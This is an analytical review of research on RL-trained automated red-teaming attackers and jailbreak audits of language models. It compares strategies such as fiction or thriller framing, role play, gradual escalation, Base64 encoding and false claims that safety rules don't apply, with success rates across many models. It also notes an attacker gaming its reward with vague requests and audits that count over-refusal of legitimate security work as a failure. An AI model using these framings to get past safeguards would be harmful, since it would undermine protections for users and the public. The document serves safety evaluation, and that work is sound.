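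Removing a model's own refusals was not enough to make it a good attacker. An uncensored version of the 14B model succeeded on 22.5% of AdvBench requests in one turn and 52.5% over several turns, slightly less than the ordinary version. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned to remove its safeguards reached only 11.6% over several turns. Following Crescendo, an existing procedure for gradual escalation, raised its success rate to 45.8%.

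Training also changed how the attacker phrased its prompts, and in one example the improvement came from phrasing, since the attacker used fiction both before and after training. The task was to obtain instructions for breaking into a secured place. The untrained 14B attacker posed as a novelist, but it surrounded its prompt with remarks about having written a prompt and asked for the instructions almost directly. GPT-4.1 refused. The trained attacker left out the remarks and placed the request inside a detailed heist scene, and GPT-4.1 answered.

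The trained attackers also worked on models they hadn't encountered during training. The table gives success rates for the 14B attacker.

| Target | One turn, AdvBench | One turn, HarmBench | Several turns, AdvBench | Several turns, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 77.5% | 67.5% | 90.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 61.0% | 92.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.1% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 86.0% |

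These results suggest that the attacker had found weaknesses common to several models, or had become better at writing prompts. They don't show how much training helped, because the table of transfer results has no figures for the untrained attacker.

SEMA, an earlier trained attacker, writes all its turns before seeing any answer, whereas AdvGRPO responds to each answer. When both started from the same 14B model, SEMA did slightly better against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench (92.5% to AdvGRPO's 90.0%) but worse on HarmBench (84.5% to 91.0%). It also did worse on HarmBench against the other three targets. Both attackers trained on AdvBench requests, and the Microsoft researchers think SEMA's strategies may fit those requests too closely. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of reading the answers.

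### Convergence on thrillers and crime novels

The trained AdvGRPO attacker used a narrow range of strategies. For requests about identity theft, fraud and false news, it almost always asked for help with a thriller or crime novel and varied only the wording. The researchers tried two remedies that act on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model writes one at a time.

The attacker's entropy fell as training made it more predictable. Entropy measures how evenly the attacker spreads probability across the possible tokens at each position. It is calculated as −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each token. It is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5.

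The first remedy was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability across more tokens. It applied only to the first five tokens of each prompt, where the researchers expected the attacker to settle on a strategy, and only when the average entropy of those tokens fell below 2. The bonus was larger when the attacker was doing badly. Its maximum weight was hard to set, because prompts remained coherent at 0.1, but at 0.15 entropy rose out of control and the attacker wrote nonsense.

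The second remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization, rescales each token's adjustment instead of adding a bonus. It estimates whether each adjustment would raise or lower entropy, then scales them so that the increases and decreases cancel out.

The researchers trained three 14B attackers for 200 steps each, one without a remedy and one with each of the two remedies. Each attacker then wrote eight prompts for every AdvBench test request.

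| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With the second remedy, the attacker kept writing thrillers, but with the entropy bonus it also posed as a documentary maker, a screenwriter, a security consultant or the designer of a training course. The researchers regard the new roles as surface changes, since every version places the request in an innocent fictional or professional setting. A finer classification, such as the ten styles of Samvelyan and colleagues, would separate a novelist's request for a scene from a consultant's appeal to professional authority. Either way, the attacker did not move to misspellings, dialect or other strategies that alter the wording.

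Entropy is a poor measure of strategic variety. An attacker that always writes thrillers but picks the hero's name at random from 20 possibilities has an entropy of 3.0 at that choice, while one that picks evenly between two different strategies has an entropy of only 0.69. An attacker can therefore earn an entropy bonus more easily by varying names than by varying strategies.

Success fell by more than ten points when the bonus led the attacker to vary its settings. This may be because fiction is the best strategy, or because the bonus also disturbed the attacker's choice of words. The results do not separate novels from documentaries or training courses, so we can't compare fiction with the other settings directly. It is also unclear whether training caused the convergence, because the comparison covers only trained attackers, and the untrained one had already posed as a novelist in the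 heist example. Counting strategies before and after training would show how much of the preference was already there.

### Training the target alongside the attacker

Changing the target might make an attacker abandon a narrow strategy. The Microsoft researchers tried this by alternating between ten training steps for the attacker and ten for the target. The target, Qwen2.5-7B, earned one reward for resisting harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones helpfully, so refusing everything would lose it the second reward.

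They first trained the attacker alone. When both models started untrained, the target soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. The next table gives the success rates of four collections of attacks against the trained target. The last row is for AdvGame, another method that trains an attacker and a target together.

| Target | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | WildGuardTest |
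|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| With the 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| With the 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |

The target trained with AdvGRPO became much safer but remained weaker than AdvGame's on two collections of attack prompts. One is WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, which covers a wide range of strategies. The other consists of prompts that circulated among users, many of which ask the model to play a character without rules. The researchers suggest that the target learned too little about such attacks because its own attacker rarely used them. That is plausible, but AdvGame's different training method may also explain some of the gap.

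With the stronger defense, the target answered somewhat fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones. The share it answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8% with the 14B attacker and to 95.6% with the 7B attacker.

The attacker's reward fell as the target improved, then fluctuated until both settled after about 500 steps. The researchers interpret the fluctuations as each side learning new strategies, but new phrasings of old strategies could produce the same reward curve. They stopped training once the attack reward leveled off because they feared the target would otherwise adapt too closely to the attacker's narrow range of attacks.

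### Rewards for being different

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not train it to vary its strategy. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker a separate goal for each attack and an additional reward for differing from its earlier attempts. They measured the difference with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means. The additional reward encourages variety between whole prompts, which an entropy bonus doesn't do directly. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the method produced attacks that were effective and diverse.

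The result depends on which earlier texts the program compares each new prompt with. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) rewarded the attacker for prompts that differed from a fixed set it had written before training. An attacker can earn this reward by writing the same kind of prompt every time, as long as that kind is unlike the original set.

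The NVIDIA researchers wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in ordinary language. They trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker. A much larger model wrote specific examples of each goal and 20 ways to disguise it, such as presenting it as academic research. Each instruction to the attacker combined a goal, an example and a disguise. The attacker earned 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for an output in the wrong format. A language model judged success by answering five yes-or-no questions written for that goal.

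Without a reward for variety, training raised the success rate on the original goals from 34% to 85%. On new goals, such as malware or code that requires nonexistent software packages, it rose from 21% to 29%. The second pair of figures comes from programs that check answers for specific features, so it isn't directly comparable with the first. For some new goals, the instructions also no longer matched what these programs checked for, which made success impossible.

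The trained attacker wrote longer and more complex prompts, with role play and detailed demands about the answer. It usually used the disguise given in its instructions, so the variety of its strategies came largely from the larger model that wrote those instructions. Even so, its successful prompts were on average slightly more alike than the untrained attacker's. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse. Training therefore often makes an attacker's prompts less varied, but this doesn't always accompany success.

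Adding the reward for difference helped in one setup. Success on the original goals fell slightly, but success on new goals rose, and the successful prompts became more varied than those of the untrained attacker. When Padmakumar and colleagues added the reward to their best setup, training broke down and the attacker succeeded very rarely. They gave success and difference equal weight and didn't have the computing resources to try other combinations. Even when the measured variety rose, they saw no new features in the prompts they read, so the higher score is weak evidence of new strategies.

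Earlier experiments by the same group used simpler rewards, with one goal at a time and a search program as the judge. For malware, the program only checked whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script, which often produced harmless code but still earned the full reward. When its instructions included a sample attack, the attacker sometimes just copied the sample. The researchers saw little of this behavior after they switched to many goals, varied instructions and a language model judge, but they made all three changes together, so it's unclear which mattered most.

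### Rewards when successes are rare

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also tests each prompt on a weakened copy of the target, to help the attacker learn when the target itself refuses nearly everything. The copy is made by fine-tuning the target on harmful answers. A prompt earns 0 if both models resist, 1 if only the weakened copy gives a harmful answer, and 2 if both do.

The extra reward can train the attacker to exploit the copy's weaknesses rather than the target's. Suppose strategy A succeeds on 90% of attempts against the copy and 5% against the target, while strategy B succeeds on 40% and 30%. A earns an average reward of 0.95 and B earns 0.70, so training would favor A even though B succeeds six times as often against the target.

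Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing copies of the model they weakened to different degrees. Normally, a prompt that works on one copy should also work on every weaker one. They look for the point where exceptions suddenly become more common, which suggests that the harmful training has damaged the model more generally. They then use the last copy before that point.

Auto-RT divides the attacker into two models. The first describes a strategy and the second applies it to a request. Training changes only the first, so the system learns how to choose strategies. Before the system queries the target, a program checks whether the strategy is too similar to earlier ones and whether the rewritten request has kept its meaning. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. In the conference version of *Auto-RT*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a later form of this step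 "dynamic strategy pruning".

Liu and colleagues tested the checks and the weakened copy separately on ten targets. The table shows averages calculated from their results. Higher similarity means the strategies are less varied.

| Version | Success rate | Similarity of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 18% | 0.57 |
| With early checks | 21% | 0.52 |
| With weakened copy | 26% | 0.60 |
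| With both | 36% | 0.50 |

The weakened copy raised the success rate on all ten targets, but it made the strategies more alike on seven of them. More frequent rewards helped the attacker improve without encouraging it to explore. The early checks raised success slightly and variety more clearly. Combining the two methods produced higher success and more variety than either did alone.

These success rates are somewhat inflated because they are averages for the best 100 strategies, which Liu and colleagues chose using the same test requests. The similarity scores also don't identify the strategies, so they can't show whether different targets led the attacker to prefer different ones.

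A trained attacker can miss effective strategies, as Auto-RT did against R2D2, a model trained to resist automated attacks. Auto-RT had a success rate of 12%, while an attacker that wrote strategies from four examples, without any reinforcement learning, reached 27% with its best strategies.

### What happens when the reward changes

Grading a reward instead of making it all-or-nothing can also make it more frequent. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds on four small open models. Its attacker is a small neural network that, much like a bandit algorithm, picks one of five operations, such as expanding, shortening or rephrasing a prompt template. A helper language model then carries out the operation. The starting templates came from existing handwritten attacks, and the program added successful variations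 to the collection.

The graded reward measures how similar the target's answer is to a reference answer from a model without safety training. The all-or-nothing reward requires a similarity above 0.7 and no common refusal phrases. The final success rate uses nearly the same rule as the all-or-nothing reward.

| Target | Plain requests | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
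| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The paper's abstract names graded rewards as a main driver of success, but they did better than all-or-nothing rewards on only two of these four targets. Mohammedalamen and colleagues reasonably argue that the all-or-nothing reward comes too rarely on a target that often refuses, while on an easier target the graded reward can lead the attacker toward answers that only resemble successful ones. When they added filters that blocked many prompts and answers, the graded reward did better in every combination. This fits their explanation, although the differences between the two Llama results are small and their intervals overlap.

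Similarity to a reference answer is a weak test of harm. In one example, the attacker asked about teaching children to access and use firearms, and succeeded after 18 steps by placing the question in an interrogation scene from a film. The answer was very similar to the reference, but it covered local laws, a child's maturity, safe storage and qualified instruction. If an attacker comes to prefer film scenes because of such results, that preference could reflect the scoring rule more than a failure of the target's safeguards.

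The researchers also increased the number of operations from five to ten, adding some such as professional framing and translation. The attacker then succeeded less often, even though the original five were still available, probably because it had too few attempts to learn which of the ten worked. Giving an attacker more options without more attempts can therefore lead it to prefer less effective ones.

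Longer sequences of operations helped against the two Llama models. Against Qwen3-4B, sequences of five steps did best, and against Tiny Aya the length made little difference. Adding a large bonus for reaching a similarity threshold didn't help on any target. Training on 20 requests worked better than training on five or on all 520. The study reports success rates but not how often the attacker picked each operation, so it's unclear whether a change of reward altered its choices or only how well it timed the same ones.

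### Rewards over a whole conversation

When an attack takes several turns, the training method also has to divide the reward among them. DialTree gives the whole conversation a reward of 1 if any answer passes a classifier's threshold and 0 otherwise. In a successful conversation, a harmless opening question therefore gets the same reward as the final prompt.

AdvGRPO scores each answer separately. Suppose the three answers in a successful conversation earn 0.12, 0.30 and 0.72 as the subject moves closer to the request. AdvGRPO compares turns both within and across conversations. If these three turns formed the group, the first two would score below the average of 0.38, so the attack reward alone would make the attacker less likely to open so gently. DialTree would give all three turns the same reward.

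AdvGRPO's second reward works against this tendency in longer conversations by rating how well the prompts progress and how they pace the escalation. Gradual escalation by the trained attacker is therefore hard to interpret, because it might exploit a weakness in the target, but the reward also favors it directly.

DialTree explores conversations as a tree. At each point, the attacker writes four possible next turns, and the target answers each one. The program discards branches that have the wrong format or go off topic, then keeps a random selection of the rest. Training can then compare different continuations of the same opening, which is a better comparison than one between four unrelated conversations.

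The attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, first learned from 397 example conversations and then trained against the very small Llama-3.2-1B. In conversations of up to five turns, it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench requests across 12 other models, compared with about 37% for the next-best method. Its success rate was 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.5% against gpt-oss-20b.

The strategies that DialTree learned clearly weren't limited to the small model. The researchers also say that it discovered strategies absent from the 397 examples. High success rates can't establish that claim, since DialTree could achieve them by making better use of the strategies in those examples. The all-or-nothing reward allows gradual openings but doesn't encourage variety.

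### Separating the reward from the target

The preference for vague requests for a security script most clearly came from the reward, because any target that answered with harmless code would have reinforced it. The researchers also explicitly reward AdvGRPO for attending to the strategy in its instructions and to the pacing of a conversation, so those preferences have a source outside the target.

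Changing the target can change how well an attack strategy works, even when the reward stays the same. Longer sequences helped Mohammedalamen and colleagues' attacker against Llama but not against Qwen, which suggests that the two models differ in how much persistence it takes to get an answer. This is evidence about attack length, not about a preference for fiction or role play.

AdvGRPO's attacker probably came to prefer thrillers for several reasons. GPT-4.1 must have answered many of them, or training would not have continued to favor them, and their success on three other models suggests that those models share the weakness. But the starting model could already pose as a novelist, the instructions specified a strategy, and the reward gave partial credit for detailed harmless stories. Once thrillers worked reliably, the attacker rarely tested anything else, so its preference is good evidence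 that fiction works on GPT-4.1 but little evidence that it works better than every alternative.

A more informative experiment would train several copies of the same attacker against one target, with the same reward for harmful answers, but instruct each copy to start with a different strategy. If all the copies moved to fiction, the target would be the likely reason. If each copy kept its original strategy, the starting instructions would explain more of the preference. Researchers could repeat the experiment with another target, and then with another reward, to measure how much each contributes. They would need to count the strategies before and after training.

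## Audits that compare strategies and request types across models

An adaptive attacker that chooses its own strategies collects more evidence on the ones it prefers. In an audit, the tester assigns the attacks instead. To audit three restaurant assistants, a tester could ask each one for the same 40 recipes, once with a story and once in dialect. Each strategy would get 40 trials per assistant on the same requests, so neither early luck nor an uneven mix of requests could favor one strategy. The tester could also use the results to check whether all three assistants guard the sauce recipe better than the bread recipe.

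The results still depend on how the tester writes and chooses prompts. Forty badly written stories are poor evidence of how well stories work in general, and prompts chosen because they worked before will produce higher success rates than prompts chosen at random.

### Cisco's audit of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report Cisco's audit of 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. The models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each one received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total. The researchers also analyzed 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the target's answers.

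The multi-turn attacks belong to five families of strategy: role play, misleading or ambiguous context, reframing a request after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and gradual escalation. The researchers left out a sixth family because it had too few attacks per model.

This table gives the success rates of nine of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
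| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The models rank very differently on the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Nova 2 Lite on single-turn prompts, but its multi-turn attack success rate was nine times as high. All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. But the difference between Nova 2 Lite and Claude Opus 4.5 is within the margin of error, because each model faced only about 466 multi-turn attacks.

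The Nova models probably did better in the multi-turn test because the two tests used different requests and methods. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly for their high success rates, and the single-turn set may have included methods that work on Nova but that the multi-turn attackers didn't use. Extra turns alone can't explain the difference, because a multi-turn attacker could open with any single-turn prompt that works and should therefore succeed at least as often on the same requests. The reversal is good evidence that a model's single-turn rank doesn't predict its multi-turn rank in these tests. Measuring the effect of the extra turns would require using the same requests in both tests.

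The two versions of Grok differ only in their reasoning setting, so they allow a cleaner comparison. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate by about 45 percentage points and the single-turn rate by 10.

Cisco's earlier audit of eight open models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn attacks. The Nova results show that this pattern doesn't hold for every model.

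The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and each conversation contains about five attacks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of conversations with at least one success could therefore be much higher than the 11% multi-turn rate. It would be about 45% if five attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed independently, and 11% if they always succeeded or failed together.

Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection. In Cisco's announcement of the audit, Conley and Chang recommend such protection and say that the findings help shape products like Cisco AI Defense. Cisco also chose the prompts and used its own testing process to judge which attacks had succeeded. Conley and Chang did not judge the outcomes again, so their rates include any errors the original judges made.

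The tests also used the models without the extra filters or instructions that a finished product may have. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang accepts that these safeguards reduce the risk but argues that they don't eliminate it.

### Whether models differ more than strategies

Across all 15 models, role play had the highest success rate of the five strategy families, at 29.89%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.04%. Within each family, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points. Conley and Chang conclude that strategy labels mainly separate models, and that the strategies differ much less in average difficulty.

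This comparison exaggerates the contrast. The gap between the highest and lowest values tends to be larger among 15 than among five. Each model's rate within a family also comes from about 93 attacks, whereas a family's overall rate comes from about 1,400. If all 15 models had the same true rate of 27.5%, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest by about 16 points on average.

A gap of 80 points is still far too large to be due to chance. The standard deviation gives a fairer comparison, because it doesn't grow just because there are more values. It is about 24 points for the 15 models' overall rates and at most 5.4 points for the five families, whatever the rates of the middle three. Two very vulnerable models, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning, account for much of the spread among models. Without them, overall rates still range from 7.89% to 43.47%.

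So it mattered more which model Cisco attacked than which family of strategies it used. But the choice of strategy could still matter a great deal for an individual model, because averages can hide opposite weaknesses:

| | Role play | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 25% | 25% |

Here the two strategies look equally effective overall, but an attacker that learned from Model A would come to prefer role play and one that learned from Model B would come to prefer escalation. A researcher should compare the five families within each model to find out how much strategy matters. Conley and Chang report that Grok without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five, and that success rates still varied materially between families on models with low overall rates. Some of that variation is probably chance. If a model's true rate were 12%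 for every family, the highest and lowest of its five measured rates would still differ by about eight percentage points on average.

Role play's overall lead over gradual escalation is more reliable, though less certain than it looks from the number of attacks. If all 6,986 attacks were independent, the lead of almost ten points would have a margin of error of about three points. But attacks in the same conversation probably aren't independent. In the extreme case, where each conversation counts as only one independent result, the margin would be seven points. Role play would still be ahead, but its true lead could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points.

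### Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, tested many combinations of attacks on a single model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They used the platform of their employer, the security company Dreadnode, where an operator describes the test in ordinary language and an AI agent chooses and runs the attacks. The case study used 68 harmful requests as goals and took about three hours.

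The agent used three attack programs. Crescendo escalates gradually over several turns, while Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) and Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP) write many versions of a prompt and develop the most promising ones. The agent combined these programs with five ways of presenting the request: role play, a false claim that safety rules don't apply, another language, Base64 (a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits), or no change. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote the attacks and judged the answers.

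The agent chose the attack types and presentations itself, so some strategies may have had easier goals than others. It ran 674 attacks, fewer than the 1,020 needed to try each goal once with every combination of program and presentation.

The reported success rate of 85% also overstates how often the attacks succeeded. Dheekonda and colleagues count 401 full successes, 20 partial successes and 253 refusals among the 674 attacks, which gives a success rate of 59.5%, or 62.5% with partial successes included. The 85% matches the 573 attacks counted as "findings", which scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 421 scored at least 0.5, the same number as the full and partial successes combined. The other 152 appear to be attacks that the paper also classes as refusals.

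The rates for the three programs are higher still:

| Program | Success rate | Average trials per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 100% | 9.4 |
| GAP | 100% | 8.6 |
| TAP | 96% | 25.4 |

If every attack used one of these programs, the overall success rate per attack would be at least 96%. These figures must therefore define success differently from the 85% figure or use a different denominator. They may count a goal as a success if any attack on it worked, and a program would then score higher because the agent combined it with more presentations.

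The number of attacks per program is also uncertain, but the totals narrow it down. The study had 7,727 trials, each of which was one attempt within an attack. If each program's average covered the 68 goals once, there could be at most 2,951 trials. The averages fit the real total only if they are per attack, which would mean that TAP accounted for about 87 to 115 of the 674 attacks. A success rate of 96% over 100 attacks would have a confidence interval from 90 to 98%, but only if the rate counts attacks. It is safer to conclude that all three programs could break this target than to rank them.

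Dheekonda and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 100% of the time when the request was presented as role play or with the false claim about safety rules, 80% when it was left unchanged and 75% when it was encoded in Base64. They take the Base64 result as a sign that the target has some resistance to encoded text, but Base64 did no better than no change, and the target may sometimes have misread the code instead of recognizing the harm. If the agent used the five presentations equally often, each had about 135 attacks. The intervals for Base64 (67 to 82%) and no change (72 to 86%) would then overlap, while both 100% rates would be clearly higher. Even when the presentation was left unchanged, the attack program still rewrote the prompts.

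Crescendo was one of the most successful attacks in this study, but gradual escalation was the least successful family in Cisco's. These results are compatible because Dreadnode tested a program that could make several attempts at each goal against one fairly weak target, while Cisco measured the success rate per attack across 15 models. A strategy's name doesn't specify how persistently the attacker uses it.

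Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that success against a mid-sized model from April 2025 is weak evidence of how the attacks would perform against current leading models. Dheekonda told the publication that the study used Kimi because more strictly trained models sometimes refused to set up the attacks. The study used no separate judge to check Kimi's verdicts. Nobody has formally compared the agent's choice of strategies with that of human experts.

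### Which requests succeed most often

Cisco's audit covers many kinds of request, and its two tests again need separate treatment. In the single-turn test, hate speech had the highest success rate of any content type across the 15 models, at 27.5%, followed by profanity at 26.5% and specialized advice at 23.2%. The multi-turn test uses narrower categories. Among those with at least 50 attacks, the rates ranged from 3.7% to 61.3%:

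| Request type | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 46 of 75 | 61.3% |
| Human exploitation | 42 of 75 | 56.0% |
| Forest exploitation | 38 of 75 | 50.7% |
| Branded content | 36 of 75 | 48.0% |
| Prompt extraction | 31 of 75 | 41.3% |
| Bomb threats | 2 of 54 | 3.7% |

The higher rate for murder in one test than for profanity in the other does not show that the models guard better against profanity than against violence. Cisco's researchers deliberately included difficult attacks for violent content. Conley and Chang warn that the rates describe this selection of prompts, not how often such failures happen in practice. The large gap between murder and bomb threats, both violent topics, also suggests that the particular requests matter a great deal. A category with 75 attacks on 15 models has only five attacks per model, so it has at most five different requests if every model got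 the same ones.

Five attacks per model are far too few to show whether the order of request types holds across models. Each rate can only be a multiple of 20%. If a model's true rate were 40% for two request types, its measured rates for them would still differ by at least 20 points about three times out of four. Conley and Chang therefore treat these categories as leads for further testing.

The method of asking can matter more for some topics than for others. Conley and Chang divide the single-turn prompts into "procedures", which are closer to phrasings or templates than to broad strategies. Imposter AI had the highest success rate, at 37.5%, followed by soft paraphrase at 29.2% and system prompts at 27.7%. Conley and Chang also compare the ten most successful procedures across four broad content categories, because a procedure that works in all four needs a different remedy from one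 that works in a single category.

In a test of AI agents that use customer-management software, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) measures how many rounds of revision its automated attacker needed to succeed on every task in each risk category. This offers another way to compare request types, and it can still show which category is hardest when the success rate reaches 100% in all of them. The study also found that no single attack strategy dominated, but its attacker improved its own attacks, so the strategies' success rates don't come from an equal test of each.

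*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September 2026 test of six models by Scale AI, which evaluates models for AI developers and other clients. People wrote 1,849 single-turn prompts about cyber misuse, covering eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model classified an answer as a violation if the answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

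The most vulnerable model, an open one, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. With this many prompts, chance accounts for only about two points of the 44%. A topic's difficulty therefore depends on the model. If topics such as cyber misuse and hate speech were ranked by difficulty for the open model, the order could be completely different for one of the two best closed models.

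### Weak refusals and disputed harms

A high success rate for a request type can mean that a model's safeguards are weak, or that its developer never intended it to refuse those requests. For example, a developer may reasonably let users ask for a story with swearing. In Dreadnode's case study, a software engineer job advertisement that used gendered language received the maximum score of 1.0, as did a complete ransomware program. The advertisement's severity rating was one level lower, but the success rate counts both equally.

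This can reverse a comparison of models. Suppose an audit has 100 requests that everyone agrees a model should refuse and 100 that developers disagree about:

| | Agreed harms | Disputed harms | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 42.5% |
| Model B | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30.0% |

Model A has the higher overall failure rate, although it is six times less likely to fail on the agreed harms. An attacker rewarded equally for agreed and disputed harms would learn to ask Model A for the disputed ones.

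Repeating each request in plain form, as Chouldechova and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two explanations. If the model refuses the plain request but answers it when it is part of a story, the safeguard has failed, judged by the model's refusal of the plain version.

Another remedy is to leave out disputed requests. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, did this for a leaderboard with 1,000 adversarial prompts, choosing requests that most developers would agree a model should guard against. This makes the models easier to compare but leaves the disputed requests untested. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) instead defines harm more specifically. Each of its 500 prompts on national security and public safety has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer.

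Computer security is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same help. For example, a port scanner finds open connections on a network, which a security team may want to close and a criminal may want to use. Oathout and colleagues therefore score the request and the answer separately. Graders rate how harmful the request is before they see the answer, so that a dangerous answer can't make an innocent question look malicious. They then judge how much the answer helped by what the user would still have to do. Someone with a general explanation must still write the program and find a target, while someone with working code may only need a target.

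The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. A working scanner is a medium-severity failure if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Fictional framing and claims about the user's profession don't change the score, because graders judge what the prompt asks for. This avoids rewarding a strategy just for making a request sound more or less dangerous.

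Oathout and colleagues also count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. They write four versions of a request on one topic and check whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model that refused all four would score perfectly against attackers but be useless to defenders. To measure refusals of legitimate requests in real use, Scale Labs analyzed 2,390 interactions from a college network defense competition.

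Developers also change what they permit. The security company NeuralTrust writes in its summary of the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic's safeguards now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block the same work on compiled programs. An older test might count both as harmful. Attacks on Opus 5 could then have a higher measured success rate than attacks on its predecessor, even if Opus 5 is no easier to deceive.

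### Strategy results in system cards

Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish a success rate for each family of strategies whenever they release a model. System cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety, would be an obvious place for these figures.

The system card for Opus 5 includes a qualitative comparison of this kind. Anthropic reports that the model behaved similarly to its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn tests, but that its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable. NeuralTrust's summary adds that Opus 5 is more susceptible to requests presented as fiction, role play or mock-ups. This is consistent with Cisco's audit, in which role play ranked first, although comparing the two would require a success rate and a number of trials for each strategy.

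The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) group results by request type and number of attempts, not by strategy. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models. Another uses attackers that adapt over several turns. In that test, the target succeeds only if it resists all n attempts, so its success rate is 100% minus ASR@n. Both tests use the model without the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products. The results can show which topics are riskier and how much persistence helps an attacker, but not whether the model is more vulnerable to fictional framing than to gradual escalation.

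The origin of the fixed prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI instructed the attackers to find prompts that worked on earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges in the card that those models' lower refusal rates are therefore expected. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on their own random tenth of all prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the older model fails on, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90%.

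In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If those prompts also came from attacks on earlier models, part of the difference is due to how the prompts were selected. Astra may also have learned to resist only the attacks it was trained on. As one check on this, the system card says that half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

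## Tests of whether a preferred strategy survives retraining of the target

An attacker may prefer to write stories because the target handles them badly, or because of its own habits, its reward or early luck. Retraining the target to resist stories helps to separate these causes. If the preference came from a weakness in the target, stories should succeed less often after retraining, and a new attacker should come to prefer something else. If the new attacker still writes mostly stories even though they now fail, the preference came from the attacker or its reward.

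The formula for an ideally trained attacker gives how far the preference should move after the target is retrained. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the attacker used fiction 73% of the time. If retraining cut fiction's success rate from 60% to 5% and left dialect at 50%, a new attacker would use fiction 1% of the time. The new attacker has to be trained from the original weights, because strategy collapse in the old one could keep it from trying dialect.

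Retraining the target lets the experimenter choose what to change. Testing an attacker on a different model, as Zymet and colleagues did with their selector, also changes the target, but two models differ in many ways at once.

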